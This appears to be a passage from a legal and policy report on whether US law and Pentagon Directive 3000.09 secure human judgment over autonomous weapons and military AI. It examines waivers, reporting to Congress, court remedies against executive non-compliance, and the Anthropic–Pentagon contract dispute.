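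The directive has outlasted three changes of party in the White House, while Biden's main AI directives did not last long after one. It probably survived partly because it prohibits so little. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons.

The central clause requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People can exercise their judgment beforehand, when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and the clause does not require them to control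 it by hand.

The current version, Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), sorts weapons by what the operator does.

| Type of weapon | What the operator does | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets | Not required |
| Supervised autonomous | Can stop the weapon, which selects and attacks targets itself | Required, except for defending bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles |
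| Unsupervised autonomous | Activates the weapon | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

In Baum and Laux's terms, a semi-autonomous weapon has a human gate before each target or group of targets, and a supervised weapon has a switch. An unsupervised weapon's only gate is the decision to activate it.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any air-defence radar it finds within a ten-kilometre square during the next hour. The commander has chosen the type of target, the place and the time, and the drone picks the individual radars. Now suppose the commander sends 500 drones to attack armed men anywhere in a province for a month. The directive requires weapons to stay within the time and area the commander intends, which here are a month and a whole province. The law of war would still apply, but it is much harder to say whether the commander has exercised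 an "appropriate" level of judgment, and the directive gives reviewers little help.

The central clause is also a design requirement. A weapon can allow a level of judgment that hurried operators never exercise, although the directive separately requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise it.

Software that is not part of a weapon system falls outside the directive. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One officer checking all of them in sequence would have had 86 seconds for each, though many officers presumably shared the work. The example shows how much of the choice of targets can happen before a weapon is involved. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat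 the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

### The senior review and its waiver

A weapon that needs senior review must pass it twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering on the panel. They must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Any of them can block the weapon, so they are veto players of a kind, but they all work for the same president.

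If there is an urgent military need, any of these four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. The waiver does not cover the central clause on human judgment or the rules on testing. A weapon fielded under a waiver must therefore still allow appropriate human judgment, but no senior official has to confirm that it does. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts.

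It is unclear whether any weapon has ever had to undergo the review required by the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that none had yet been required to. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual systems. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, concludes that the review had apparently never been used. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon still says little about how it applies the directive.

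The military may not have proposed any weapon that needed the review. Or the services may have fitted their weapons into the exemptions, much as civilian agencies can avoid OMB's rules by deciding that a use of AI is not high-impact. The public record does not show which explanation is right.

### Three duties to report

Congress has mostly tried to make this record less secret, at least to its own defence committees.

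| Statute | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 defence act, section 251 | Changes to the directive, with reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025 defence act, section 1066 | The approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026 defence act, section 1061 | Waivers issued under the directive | Within 30 days |

Congress made the duty to report waivers permanent by placing it in the main body of military law, as section 130g of Title 10. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, enacted in December 2025, requires each notice to explain why the Pentagon issued the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified, but the secretary may add a classified annex.

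The duty to notify Congress is useful because a waiver is otherwise easy to keep quiet. An official who has to give reasons to hostile members of Congress may also be slower to sign one. But the notice can arrive a month after the waiver, when the weapon may already be in use. Under *Chadha*, the committees also cannot cancel the waiver by a vote of their own.

The statute's larger weakness is that it applies only to waivers under Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive". Congress anticipated that the Pentagon might replace the directive, so a replacement would not end the duty to report. But if the Pentagon made the directive less demanding, it would have less to report.

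Suppose ten new weapons need senior review, and the deputy secretary waives it for four. Congress receives four notices. The Pentagon then revises the directive so that eight of the ten no longer need review, and the other two pass it. Congress now receives no notices, although senior officials review two weapons instead of six. A committee that judged oversight by the number of waivers would think it had improved.

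The other two statutes partly make up for this. The Pentagon would have to report and explain the change to the directive, and its annual report should cover any lethal autonomous weapons it then approved or deployed. Section 1061 also added legal reviews to that report. The committees could therefore notice the change, but Congress would have to pass a law to reverse it.

Section 130g also does not require anyone to tell the committees when an official skips the review without asking for a waiver, because there is then no waiver to report. Skipping the review this way would plainly breach the directive.

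### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11 made this weakness a practical concern by requiring the directive to be updated by 3 September 2026. No revised version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it. If it issued one on 3 September, it had to notify the defence committees by 3 October, but that notice need not be made public.

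The memorandum could support either a stricter or a looser directive. The White House asked for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals who exercise authority. It also told the Pentagon to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and an official who found the senior review slow could call it one. A directive based on the chain of command might name a responsible commander for each weapon without requiring that commander to judge any particular attack.

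A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The official attributed this to Directive 3000.09, but that overstates what the directive requires. Its definitions cover weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and the military may use them once senior officials approve. The statement may be accurate about current practice, but the Pentagon could change that practice without changing the directive.

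Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected mainly to the speed of the revision. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. He warned that an adversary might trigger an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system, and that an ally might then withdraw permission to use its bases or airspace. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and requested answers by 26 June.

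Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, is less worried about the revision and told NOTUS that the military will want its weapons to be reliable. Commanders do have a strong interest in weapons that do not hit their own troops. But that interest gives less protection against an unlawful order, because a perfectly reliable weapon attacks whatever its commander tells it to. Horowitz still thinks Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans have the central role in decisions about force.

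Some critics want the Pentagon to make smaller changes, or different ones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. CSIS's proposal would bring targeting software under the directive, so a revision that followed it would be stricter than the 2023 text. Yearly reviews make the rule easy to extend to new technology as well as easy to loosen.

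### What the nuclear policy statement preserved

Nuclear weapons are the one area where a human-decision requirement from the national security rules had a partial equivalent in statute. The fiscal 2025 defence act, which became law in December 2024, states a US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act remained in force when Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its companion framework.

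A president cannot repeal that statement without Congress, but it probably creates no enforceable duty. Congress wrote "should", and US courts often read general declarations in a statute as statements of what Congress would like. In *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute's "bill of rights" for people with developmental disabilities did not oblige states to provide anything. That case is only a rough guide, because it involved conditions on federal grants, where the Court expects Congress to be especially clear.

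The statement also covers less than the framework did. Suppose software analyses satellite and radar data and reports that an attack is under way. The president has ten minutes to respond and orders a launch, which officers carry out by hand. This satisfies the principle of positive human action, because people executed the decision. The framework would also have required people to stay involved in critical work that informed the president, such as judging whether the warning was real.

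The rescission left mainly a public standard in place. An officer ordered to automate part of the launch process could point to a statute and expect colleagues to know it. On Weingast's account of written limits, that could help people resist together. A memorandum that the president has withdrawn cannot help them coordinate in this way.

### The fiscal 2027 proposals

Congress took up human judgment over weapons in the annual defence bill, which LawAI, a legal research institute, calls one of its most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. Presidents rarely want to block the bill, and they may fail if they try. Trump vetoed that year's bill in December 2020, and both chambers overrode him within ten days, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

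Several senators introduced their own bills first. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 4 June, the day before Trump signed NSPM-11. It would set requirements for human judgment when the Pentagon's autonomous weapons use force. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee, and Kelly added a provision on the subject to the defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

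The committee finished its draft on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the language to a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, and substantial parts to Kelly's bill. The Republican majority accepted this language into the main text. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

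The House Armed Services Committee had approved a much more limited version on 5 June. It requires the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the Pentagon to write the rule.

| Version | Duty | Who could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Design weapons to allow appropriate human judgment | The Pentagon |
| House committee | Update the directive, considering the issues Congress lists | The Pentagon, within that list |
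| Senate committee | Ensure that personnel exercise appropriate human judgment, and build in specific controls | Congress, although the Pentagon would interpret the wording |

The House approach resembles section 104 of the AI in Government Act, which requires OMB to issue a memo but does not require the memo to provide for human review. The Pentagon could consider every issue on the list and still decide to shorten the senior review.

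The Senate text is far more specific. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, and it must have a way for someone to intervene or end an attack. Designers must include fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control and must give controllers enough data to monitor the weapon. The system must also record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The text would write the directive's existing review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

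It would also prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike the 2024 policy statement, this would be a ban, and it would fill a gap by covering the decision itself as well as its execution. It would not cover the warning the president relies on. The committee also did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

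The Senate text also covers some software that the directive misses. NOTUS reports that the text would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks unless people contribute appropriate levels of judgment. In the example of 1,000 attacks in a day, the Pentagon would have to defend how its officers checked the recommendations, even if every missile was semi-autonomous.

Liang and NOTUS describe testing and reporting duties in the text but mention no penalty, right to sue, or waiver, though a version that copied the directive's review in full would also include the deputy secretary's waiver.

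The duties also depend on people to carry them out. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to make sure that weapons work as expected against real adversaries. In the same year, the administration proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Congress sets the budget and could reject the cut, but the proposal shows how an executive could weaken the rule without changing its text.

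Congress had not finished the bill by early December 2026. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that it was still weighing chip controls for the bill that month. Critics had kept pressing for stronger terms. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) argued that the proposals left important gaps in the protection of civilians, and in October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust limits in the final version. The main reason for caution came from Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, who told NOTUS that new technology can make a policy outdated within six months.

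### What a statute adds if "appropriate" stays undefined

Writing the phrase into law would not by itself require more human judgment than the directive does. When Congress borrows an established legal phrase, US courts usually assume it also borrows its meaning, and the government has said since 2018 that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but it gave "appropriate" as an example of a word Congress uses to leave an agency some flexibility. The Pentagon's lawyers could therefore keep most of their freedom to decide what the phrase requires.

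The verb in the Senate text might matter more than the adjective. The directive requires weapons to be designed to allow human judgment, whereas the Senate text requires the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise it. If operators approved every target within two seconds, the weapon could still comply with the directive's central clause, but the Pentagon would struggle to argue that anyone had exercised judgment.

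The specific controls add the most because they do not depend on what "appropriate" means. An engineer can test whether an operator can stop a weapon or whether the weapon records why it selected a target. The controls also have a military drawback. The Congressional Research Service explains that autonomous weapons would be useful where an enemy has disrupted communications. An operator cannot supervise a drone that is out of contact. A timer that ends the mission might count as a method of termination, but it would not let anyone intervene. If the final law required live supervision, the Pentagon would have to give up some of these weapons or ask Congress for an exception.

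One of the Senate's conditions would require weapons to operate in compliance with Pentagon policy as well as international law, but the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. Leaving technical details to policy is sensible because they may need to change every year. However, the condition adds nothing to the statute's protection if the important limits are also left to policy.

A statute would also change which uses count as "lawful" under Pentagon contracts. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, which led to the dispute with Anthropic. A use that breaches only an internal directive is arguably still lawful. If Congress required human judgment by statute, a use without that judgment would fall outside the contract's terms, and a supplier would have firmer grounds to object.

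Congress would probably have to enforce the law itself, because a civilian harmed abroad would find it very hard to sue in a US court and courts are reluctant to review military decisions. It could do so by restricting funds, as it does for much smaller matters. The same defence bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would limit the Air Force secretary's travel money until officials give a briefing about a laboratory project. Congress could likewise withhold money for a weapon until it receives the senior reviewers' written approval.

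Codifying the review would fix the main weakness of section 130g, because the Pentagon could no longer exempt eight weapons out of ten by rewriting its directive. But section 130g covers waivers under the directive, so the Pentagon might not have to report waivers of a review required by statute. The drafters would need to extend the reporting duty to both kinds of waiver.

Congress could also define the key phrase using distinctions the directive already makes between people and objects, and between a specific group of targets and a general class. A statute could require a person to select the individual target or specific group in any deliberate attack on people, and keep the looser standard for attacks on missiles and empty vehicles. This would forbid weapons that US policy now permits, which may be why the Senate committee wrote "appropriate" instead.

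## Can an executive set aside a requirement that is still law?

American presidents have repeatedly set aside rules that were still law. They have usually succeeded unless someone could ask a court for a useful remedy, in which case courts have often stopped them. Most of the evidence comes from areas other than AI, because few federal statutes yet require a human decision.

### Waiver: the border barrier

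The budget office's AI memo and the Pentagon's weapons directive let officials waive rules the executive wrote for itself. Section 102(c) of a 1996 immigration act goes much further, because it lets one official waive laws that Congress wrote. It originally covered only two environmental statutes, but Congress broadened it in 2005. The secretary of homeland security can now waive "all legal requirements" that the secretary, "in such Secretary's sole discretion", decides must be set aside to build border barriers and roads quickly. The waiver takes effect as soon as the secretary publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

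Congress also restricted the courts. A challenger has 60 days to sue and can argue only that the waiver violates the Constitution, so a judge cannot review whether waiving a particular law was necessary. The losing side can appeal only by asking the Supreme Court to take the case. The Court turned down at least four such requests between 2008 and 2020. In 2019, one appeals court did hear an argument that some projects fell outside the section, but rejected it.

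Secretaries from both parties have used the power. In April 2008, Michael Chertoff waived more than 30 federal laws along hundreds of miles of border, including the Religious Freedom Restoration Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. In October 2023, Alejandro Mayorkas waived 26 laws to build barriers in one Texas county, although Biden had promised as a candidate not to build another foot of wall.

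The waiver power in section 102(c) covers only the building of barriers and roads. A secretary could not use it to let software decide asylum claims, but could use it to waive a rule that an official must assess the damage to a river before construction starts. Congress could copy the wording into other laws. Suppose a statute required an official to decide each disability claim, but let the secretary waive any legal requirement in order to clear a backlog, on the same terms as section 102(c). A claimant refused by software could then sue only on constitutional grounds, which offer little protection in American law. The limit on court review would harm the claimant as much as the waiver, because under ordinary review the claimant could at least ask a judge to decide whether there was a backlog.

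### Non-enforcement: TikTok

In April 2024, Congress passed a law to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell the American business of its video app, TikTok. If ByteDance did not sell, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving the app faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | Biden signs the act |
| 17 January 2025 | The Supreme Court unanimously upholds it |
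| 19 January 2025 | The ban takes effect |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days |
| 4 April, 19 June and 16 September 2025 | Trump extends the order |
| 25 September 2025 | Trump approves a plan for a sale and allows another 120 days |
| 22 January 2026 | The sale closes, 368 days after the ban took effect |

The act let the president postpone the ban once, for up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place. Trump never made that certification and instead told the Justice Department five times not to enforce the act.

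The Supreme Court's ruling did not stop him, because it held only that the act was constitutional and did not order anyone to enforce it. A rival company or a worried user would have struggled to bring a new case. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants, partly because courts have not traditionally heard complaints that the government failed to arrest or prosecute someone else.

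The act still had some effect. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for 24 days after Trump's first order. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical penalty was around $850 billion, and the government normally has five years to sue, longer than a presidential term. The companies restored the app only after the Justice Department gave them written assurances. Attorney General Pam Bondi later told them that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims, though a future administration might dispute her power to do so.

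The TikTok case is only partly comparable, because that law bound private companies and the president could defeat it by not enforcing it, whereas a human-decision requirement usually binds the agency itself. A closer parallel would be a law making it a crime for an official to issue refusals that no human had read. The president could tell prosecutors to ignore the offence and could pardon officials afterwards, but cannot pardon an offence before somebody commits it. Officials might therefore hesitate to rely on a promise of protection, as Apple and Google did.

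### Breach with a weak remedy: the inspectors general

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, so they might discover that an agency had stopped reviewing its software's decisions. Trump dismissed two of them in 2020, and Congress responded in 2022 by requiring the president to give it advance notice and reasons before dismissing an inspector general, according to The Washington Times (2025). The notice period is 30 days.

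On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without that notice. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports that each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Eight sued, and on 24 September Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had violated the statute but refused to reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her reasoning that an "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm". PYMNTS explains that Trump could lawfully have dismissed them again after sending Congress the notice and reasons. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* lists the case as ongoing.

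The judge measured the harm by what the inspectors would have had if Trump had followed the law, which was another month in the job. A claimant refused by software would do better under the same test, because the law would have given that person a decision by an official, who might have said yes. A court can send the claim back for an official to decide.

Lawsuits are a weak remedy because courts usually correct one case at a time. If an agency lets software refuse 10,000 people and 20 of them sue and win, the other 9,980 refusals stand unless a court sets aside the whole practice. Congress could avoid this by writing into the statute that a refusal has no effect, and existing payments continue, until a named official signs the refusal. The agency, rather than the claimant, would then have to go to court if it wanted to stop paying.

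### The right to dismiss the decision-maker

Another official kept her job after Trump skipped a required step. In August 2025, he announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause". Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* reports that a trial court blocked the dismissal while she sued and that the appeals court declined to lift the order. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, reports that the Supreme Court held on 29 June 2026 that the administration had failed to let her argue her case.

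Cook had two advantages over the inspectors general. The statute gave her a lasting claim to the job, whereas theirs only delayed their removal by a month. She was also still at work when the judge ruled, so the court only had to preserve the status quo.

Few other officials can rely on her case. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided the same day by six votes to three, the Court held that Congress may not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed such protection. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to reach the members of dozens of similar commissions (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The majority reasoned that issuing binding regulations, deciding cases inside an agency and suing on the government's behalf are executive power,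 and that the president must be able to control that power by dismissing the people who exercise it. The Court treated the Federal Reserve as an exception because of its distinct history.

Congress can still require a person to decide, but it has partly lost the ability to protect that person from dismissal over the decision. This strengthens the sceptics' argument that the executive ends up applying the rules meant to restrain it. It is unclear how much protection Congress can still give, because the Court did not rule on "inferior officers", who work under an agency's head. The Congressional Research Service notes possible consequences for ordinary civil servants and for administrative law judges, who hear appeals from people refused disability benefits. The Justice Department stopped defending these judges' job protections in February 2025. If they lost those protections, a human judge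 would still hear each claimant's appeal, but would have to worry about being dismissed for approving too many claims.

The Congressional Research Service also lists tools that Congress keeps. The Court has never questioned general rules about agency procedure, and a requirement that an official sign each refusal looks like such a rule. Congress can also set a quorum, the number of members who must be present before a commission can act. If an agency needed a board's approval to relax human review, the president could dismiss every member, but the board could then approve nothing until the Senate confirmed replacements. This works only if the board's job is to permit exceptions, because a board meant to punish breaches would also be unable to act without a quorum.

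### Who can sue

Anyone who sues in a US federal court needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. Being refused a benefit is such an injury, and courts do not usually require people who were denied a procedural right to prove that the proper procedure would have changed the result.

People whom the software has only flagged are in a weaker position to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had used software that compared only first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It wrongly flagged the 8,185 people in the lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could sue over the false alerts because the company had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in the company's files. If a statute required an official to check every fraud alert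 at a benefits agency and the agency stopped checking, people who lost their payments could sue, but people who had only been flagged might have to wait until the alert led to further consequences.

Plaintiffs with money at stake have had more success. In February 2026, importers persuaded the Supreme Court in *Learning Resources* that an emergency-powers statute gave Trump no authority to impose tariffs, one of his main policies. The administration stopped collecting those tariffs but imposed new ones under a different statute.

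People usually cannot sue to enforce a presidential directive. Under section 7(c) of NSPM-11, the memorandum creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. Biden's AI order ended with the same clause, so a person denied human review could not have sued under that order either. The clause does not protect an agency that also violates a statute or the Constitution, but the claimant must then base the case on that law.

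### Regulations that bind the agency

A claimant has a better chance if the requirement is in a regulation, because courts hold that an agency must follow its own regulations until it changes them. This is the *Accardi* doctrine, named after a 1954 Supreme Court case. Joseph Accardi, an Italian facing deportation, had asked for permission to stay. Regulations required the Board of Immigration Appeals to use its own judgment in deciding such requests. Accardi alleged that before the board ruled, the attorney general had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, which included Accardi's name. The Court held that the attorney general could not dictate the board's decision while the regulations stood, and it gave Accardi a chance to prove his allegation.

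The ruling is closely relevant to requirements for human decisions because it protected an official's own judgment from someone who had already decided the result. If a regulation required caseworkers to decide claims and the agency told them to accept whatever a program recommended, a refused claimant could make Accardi's argument. The claimant would also have to prove that the caseworkers had not decided for themselves, which Accardi failed to do. After a hearing, the trial judge found that the board members had made up their own minds, and in 1955 the Supreme Court accepted that finding.

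The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a president in *United States v. Nixon* (1974). A special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal wanted tapes of White House conversations. Nixon argued that the courts could not decide the matter because it was a dispute within the executive branch, which he headed. But the attorney general had issued a regulation that gave the prosecutor power to contest a president's claims of secrecy. The Court held that the regulation had the force of law while it remained in place, and it unanimously ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes. He complied, and he resigned 16 days after the ruling.

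Nixon's administration could have changed the regulation, as it had before. In October 1973, the acting attorney general, Robert Bork, dismissed the first special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, on Nixon's orders, although a regulation allowed this only for "extraordinary improprieties". Bork cancelled that regulation three days later. A judge ruled the dismissal illegal, but Cox had not asked for his job back. Public anger forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor with similar protection. The regulation had force in 1974 largely because cancelling it a second time would have done Nixon too much political damage, which supports Huq's argument that law and politics together restrain presidents.

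An internal manual offers less protection. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), tax agents recorded meetings with a man suspected of offering a bribe without first getting the Justice Department approval their manual required. The Supreme Court still let prosecutors use the recordings. Someone who sued an agency for ignoring OMB's AI memo would probably fail too.

### Spending bans

Congress can also forbid the executive to spend money on breaching a requirement, and people can sometimes use the ban to defend themselves. Since December 2014, Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws, although federal law still prohibits the drug. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court held that defendants could have their prosecutions halted if they had fully complied with state law. If Congress barred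 a benefits agency from spending money to recover overpayments that no official had checked, a person told to repay one could probably rely on the ban in the same way.

A spending condition is much weaker if nobody can take a breach to court. In May 2014, the Obama administration sent five Guantánamo detainees to Qatar in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier whom the Taliban had captured. It did not give Congress the 30 days' notice the law required, arguing that waiting would have endangered Bergdahl's life. Congress's audit office concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law and spent nearly $1 million without authority, but no official faced a penalty. The Pentagon's duty to tell Congress about waivers of its weapons review is the same kind of notice requirement.

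### Suppliers' contract limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI suppliers can try to require human involvement by contract. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models for purposes such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The ban on autonomous warfare was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons after a senior review, but it depended on the Pentagon keeping its promise. Judge Rita Lin explains in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

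In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all of its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

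The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law, not a company's terms of service, should decide how the military fights. Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban, which would be a serious problem for a commander under attack. Michael also feared that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation, apparently the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

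On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. Otherwise he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon issued the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

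| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| While the case was pending | Designation blocked from March | Designation stayed in force |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Missing procedural steps | Not harmless | Any error was harmless |

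Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She saw no evidence that the company would sabotage its own model, and noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own regulation, the kind of breach at issue in *Accardi*. The regulation required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon had used one from Michael, the official negotiating with the company. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

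The Washington court read the other statute far more broadly. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, objects that this turns a law against foreign espionage into a means of pressuring suppliers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on similar grounds, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), which sided with the Pentagon, had criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential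 supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

The Washington majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon sent its reasons later, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider, so the court saw no harm in the missing notice. Courts could apply this reasoning to human review. An agency might use software to refuse a claim, have an official confirm the refusal after the claimant complained, and then argue that the lack of an earlier human review made no difference. A statute could prevent this by requiring the official to decide before the refusal takes effect.

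On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

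Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore the two bans. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. A contract limit therefore lasts only while the government needs the supplier enough to accept the limit. If the Washington ruling stands, the next company that insists on human control of weapons risks losing more than its contract.

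### The order to end contracts

Trump turned the dispute into a general policy with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, while both cases were pending. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including their work as subcontractors. Agencies may terminate "for default or for convenience". The government can end a contract for convenience without accusing the company of anything, but it normally pays for work already done. A company in default may have to pay the extra cost of replacing it.

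The memorandum names no company, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that many people saw it as a response to the fight with Anthropic. Breaking Defense read it the same way and noted that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, for which the memorandum allowed a waiver. The administration could therefore keep buying from a company it had told every agency to drop.

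The White House policy against suppliers disabling military systems also covers any ability to "prevent use of" them, which affects limits that engineers build into the software. An official could argue that a model trained to refuse to select human targets breaks that policy. The supplier could answer that the memorandum containing the policy also requires AI systems to comply with the law. That answer would work if the model refused to carry out an illegal strike. If the model refused an otherwise lawful strike because no person had chosen the target, the answer would work only if Congress had passed a law requiring a person to choose.
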